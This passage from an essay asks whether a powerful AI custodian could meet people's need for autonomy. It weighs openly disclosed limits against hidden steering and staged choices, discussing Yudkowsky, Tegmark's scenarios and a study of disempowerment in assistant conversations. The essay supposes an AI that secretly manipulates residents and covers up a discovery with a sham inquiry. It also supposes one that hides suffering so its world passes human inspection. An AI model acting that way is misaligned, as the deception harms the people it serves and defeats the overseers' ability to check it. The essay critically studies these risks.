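People also seem willing to make this trade for themselves. In surveys that Weijers presented in *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), 42% of 140 Americans said they should accept a permanent place in a machine where they would only feel that they were making decisions. When another 101 people read that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, 68% said they should accept. But life in the machine would also bring far more enjoyment and no illness, and a person can value real decisions and still give them up for enough other benefits.

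### Who decides whether the need is met

One answer to Locke, Pettit and Nozick is that people are the judges of their own autonomy, a view Michaelsen and colleagues discuss. In its weak form, people's experience is part of the evidence of whether they are autonomous, and in its strong form it settles the question.

The weak form is hard to reject but doesn't support the first premise. The strong form does, but it requires a rule for which of a person's judgements counts. A woman in the staged valley says on Monday that she is free, learns about the bridge on Tuesday, and says on Wednesday that she was never free. It would be odd to accept only the judgement she made without the facts. A more plausible version relies on what she would say if she knew how the custodian had arranged her choices. Disclosed limits can pass that test because everyone already knows about them. Hidden steering passes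 for people who wouldn't mind it, but the custodian can't identify them by asking openly.

Self-determination theory gives a different answer, though not an entirely clear one. Researchers usually measure whether the need for autonomy is met by asking people about their feelings, such as whether they have a sense of choice and freedom in what they do. That seems to favour the first premise. But Deci and Ryan also compare psychological needs to nutrients, which people require in order to grow and stay well. An appetite suppressant removes hunger without providing any nutrients. If the feeling of autonomy is like the feeling of having eaten, a custodian that produced only the feeling would leave the need unmet, and the harm might take years to show.

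We can't tell from existing research whether the need works this way. People who report more autonomy tend to be healthier and happier, but for most of them the feeling is roughly accurate. To separate the feeling from the reality, researchers would need to find people who had felt free for years while controlling very little, and see whether they did well. The experiments that gave people false control over shocks and social media feeds lasted an hour at most.

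The definition of the autonomous person as acting "with awareness and congruence" doesn't settle the question either. In this theory, awareness mostly means knowing one's own motives and feelings, not other people's plans. A resident who votes for the swimming pool because she loves swimming may understand herself perfectly well, even though the custodian arranged for her to come across the idea. If the custodian persuaded her with a false story about the cost of bridges, it is much harder to say that the vote fits her values. Disclosed limits are the most compatible with autonomy under this theory, because a resident who thinks the rule about the river is sensible can follow it autonomously.

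### What writers on AI have proposed

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that a powerful AI helper could harm people in two ways. Its help could be so thorough that people's choices no longer affect how their lives turn out, or people could rely on it so completely that they stop making an effort. He considers whether the helper could prevent the second harm by pretending to be less reliable than it is. He thinks a superintelligence might manage the deception, but that people are allowed to want things about the world as well as about their own minds, including "to really steer my own life, not just believe that I do". He therefore doesn't think people should settle for merely believing that they steer their lives.

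He makes the idea of steering more exact with an example about money. An AI predicts that a woman will earn $999,750 if left alone. To make sure she has at least a million, it gives her $250. She seems to have done almost all the work, but if the AI had predicted that she would do nothing, it would have given her the whole million. A second AI gives her a million whatever she does. If *w* is what she earns, she ends up with the larger of *w* and $1,000,000 under the first policy, and with *w* + $1,000,000 under the second.

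| What she earns | Total if the AI makes up the difference | Total if the AI gives a fixed million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second AI gives her $1 million, four thousand times as much as the $250, yet it interferes less because every dollar she earns still makes her a dollar richer. Under the first AI's policy, her work makes no difference until she earns more than a million. Like ΔP, this test compares what happens when she acts with what happens when she doesn't.

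Yudkowsky has an imaginary critic object that the woman's freedom depends on how the AI reached its decision, even where it does the same thing. A reader of *Free to Optimize* suggested in the comments that it is simpler to say her freedom depends on what the AI would have done if she had worked more or less. That seems right, and it implies that hidden steering by a custodian that never fails is very close to an illusory choice. The council's vote does determine whether the valley gets a bridge. But if the custodian would have kept finding new dinner guests until the council gave up the idea, the councillors' deliberations had no more effect than the woman's first half million.

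Yudkowsky proposes a world with better rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. He points out that people learn how gravity works and build better aeroplanes, rather than praying to it for an exception. His proposal is a version of disclosed limits with the added condition that the limits don't adjust to each person. A custodian that openly vetoed whatever it disliked, case by case, would fail that condition. Another commenter doubted that the rules could stay simple, because preventing murder reliably, for example, requires recognising it, and that takes something like a mind.

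Later writers have mostly described such worlds without saying how to choose between them. Conn (2017), in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, and three of them are close to the valley:

- *Benevolent dictator*: everyone knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people think this is a good thing.
- *Protector god*: the AI intervenes only in ways that preserve people's feeling of control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.
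- *Zookeeper*: an all-powerful AI keeps some humans alive, and they feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

The dictator and the zookeeper both hold power openly, so openness can't explain why the dictator's subjects are content. Their contentment presumably depends on how much they can do within the limits and whether they accept the reasons for those limits. But Tegmark stipulates how people feel in each scenario, so the scenarios aren't evidence of how anyone would react. The same is true of *Living with AGI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post whose discussion considers a future in which people survive only as "tightly managed pets".

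*Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* describes a danger for anyone who must approve a custodian's design. The narrator inspects a world that an AI has prepared for him and finds it more wonderful the longer he looks. Whenever he has a doubt, he discovers something that resolves it, while the AI hides terrible suffering in places too complex for him to examine. An AI that is very good at making a world look right could pass any inspection, so designers would learn very little by visiting a staged valley and asking the residents whether they felt free.

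### From five minutes to a lifetime

The evidence for the second premise is fairly good in small matters, both for real choices within limits and for defaults. It is weaker for staged choices, because people who went through the magician's choice felt much less control over the result than freedom to touch the cards. An empty choice therefore seems better at making people feel willing than in control, and a resident who wants to get something done needs to feel both.

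The custodian would have advantages over a magician. It could show the council a bridge that matched the plans, including the mistake in the third arch that the engineers had argued about. By Thompson's control heuristic, that should give the councillors a strong sense of control. A good simulation could even teach real skills, since an engineer can learn about arches from a faithful model.

But all these results come from people who spend most of their time outside the experiment. Half an hour with a rigged cursor could hardly damage an I Spy participant's sense of being in charge of her life, because she still made her other decisions herself, such as what to have for dinner. The custodian would manage those decisions too. Nobody has studied people whose decisions were all managed at once, and losses of felt autonomy too small for the scales to detect in one decision might add up over thousands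 of them.

They might instead fade. A person who has grown up in the valley has nothing to compare it with, and may be as untroubled by the custodian's influence as most people are by their native language's influence on their thinking. The research on adults in ordinary societies gives no reason to prefer either guess.

The studies have also usually involved small stakes. The main exception is the Dutch organ donation study, which can't show whether the default itself made people feel less autonomous. A custodian with decisive power would routinely decide matters that important, and it would presumably steer hardest where it thought the stakes were highest.

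On the third premise, a longer duration is mostly a disadvantage for the custodian. Even a small chance of detecting each managed choice adds up to a large one if people make such choices every day. A single discovery would also do far more damage than in an experiment, because a resident who learns that the bridge is fake has reason to doubt the town, the letters and her husband. Staged choices are the most vulnerable, since one mistake that reveals the staging can end the whole arrangement and destroy the trust the custodian would need for any more honest design.

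The custodian might still conceal its steering much better than people can. Experimenters have small budgets, write up what they did and usually tell the participants at the end. A custodian that ran the valley's communications would have none of these limits, so the failures of human deceivers are weak evidence that it would fail. Evidence about successful deception is also necessarily incomplete, because nobody can count the cases that went undetected.

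Lasting resentment is even harder to predict. If the custodian discloses the limits on people's choices, they won't later discover that they never had a freedom they believed in, and they may come to accept limits that seem final. If it steers people secretly or stages their choices, it spends years in effect telling them that the decisions were theirs. After a discovery it could apologise, or it could manage the anger with a new deception to protect the old one, such as a public inquiry that looked independent and found very little.

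### What present AI assistants can show

No AI system has the powers of a custodian, but many people already hand some of their decisions to an AI. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harm from this in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect users' privacy, the team had other Claude models read and classify the conversations.

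They count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. They looked mainly for the *potential* for each of these, because one can seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values. An assistant might confirm a user's belief that the government is stalking him, tell a woman that her boyfriend is toxic and that she must leave him, or write every message that a man sends to someone he is courting.

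Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe cases of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software. People usually asked "what should I do" and accepted the answer without being pushed, and they rarely objected.

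Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs up than average. Where there were signs of actual harm, users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, but those who seemed to have acted against their own values gave much lower ones. Some of the latter wrote things like "it wasn't me" about a message the assistant had drafted for them. Their low ratings partly reflect the study's method, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret.

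The high ratings fit the second premise. People can hand over a decision, or come to believe something false, and be pleased with the conversation. But a thumbs up doesn't measure whether the user felt autonomous. A man who gets a good love letter may approve of the letter and feel that it has nothing to do with him. Sharma and colleagues also didn't compare these ratings with how the same users would have rated a reply that left the decision to them. They allow that the ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer to others, in which case satisfying it needn't harm anyone's autonomy.

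An assistant also differs from a custodian in more important ways. The man can close the window, ask a friend or send nothing. The assistant isn't steering him to vote for a plan for the valley, and he came to it for help. The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone for a month, let alone a lifetime, and they would have missed a user who regretted sending a message but never came back to say so. Their figures therefore provide almost no evidence about the third premise.

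Even their definition leaves out who holds power, which is what distinguishes a custodian. Sharma and colleagues deliberately define empowerment within a person's circumstances, so a prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values counts as empowered. A resident who has been told the limits on his choices could get a perfect score while having no say over the river. Locke's man would lose points only for believing that he could leave. Residents of the staged valley would fail because they are wrong about nearly everything. The researchers leave the question of who holds power to work on what Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) call gradual disempowerment, the loss of human influence as AI systems take over more of the economy and culture.

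The ratings matter most for how a custodian might learn to treat people. Developers partly train assistants with preference models, which predict which of several replies people would like best. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 invented prompts that invited a disempowering answer, generating 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies the model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. So training on such a model wouldn't necessarily push a custodian towards taking over people's decisions, but it wouldn't reliably prevent that either. Complaints would be little help as a safeguard, because a custodian would hear from the man who regretted his message but not from the one who still believed the government was following him and was grateful to have been told.
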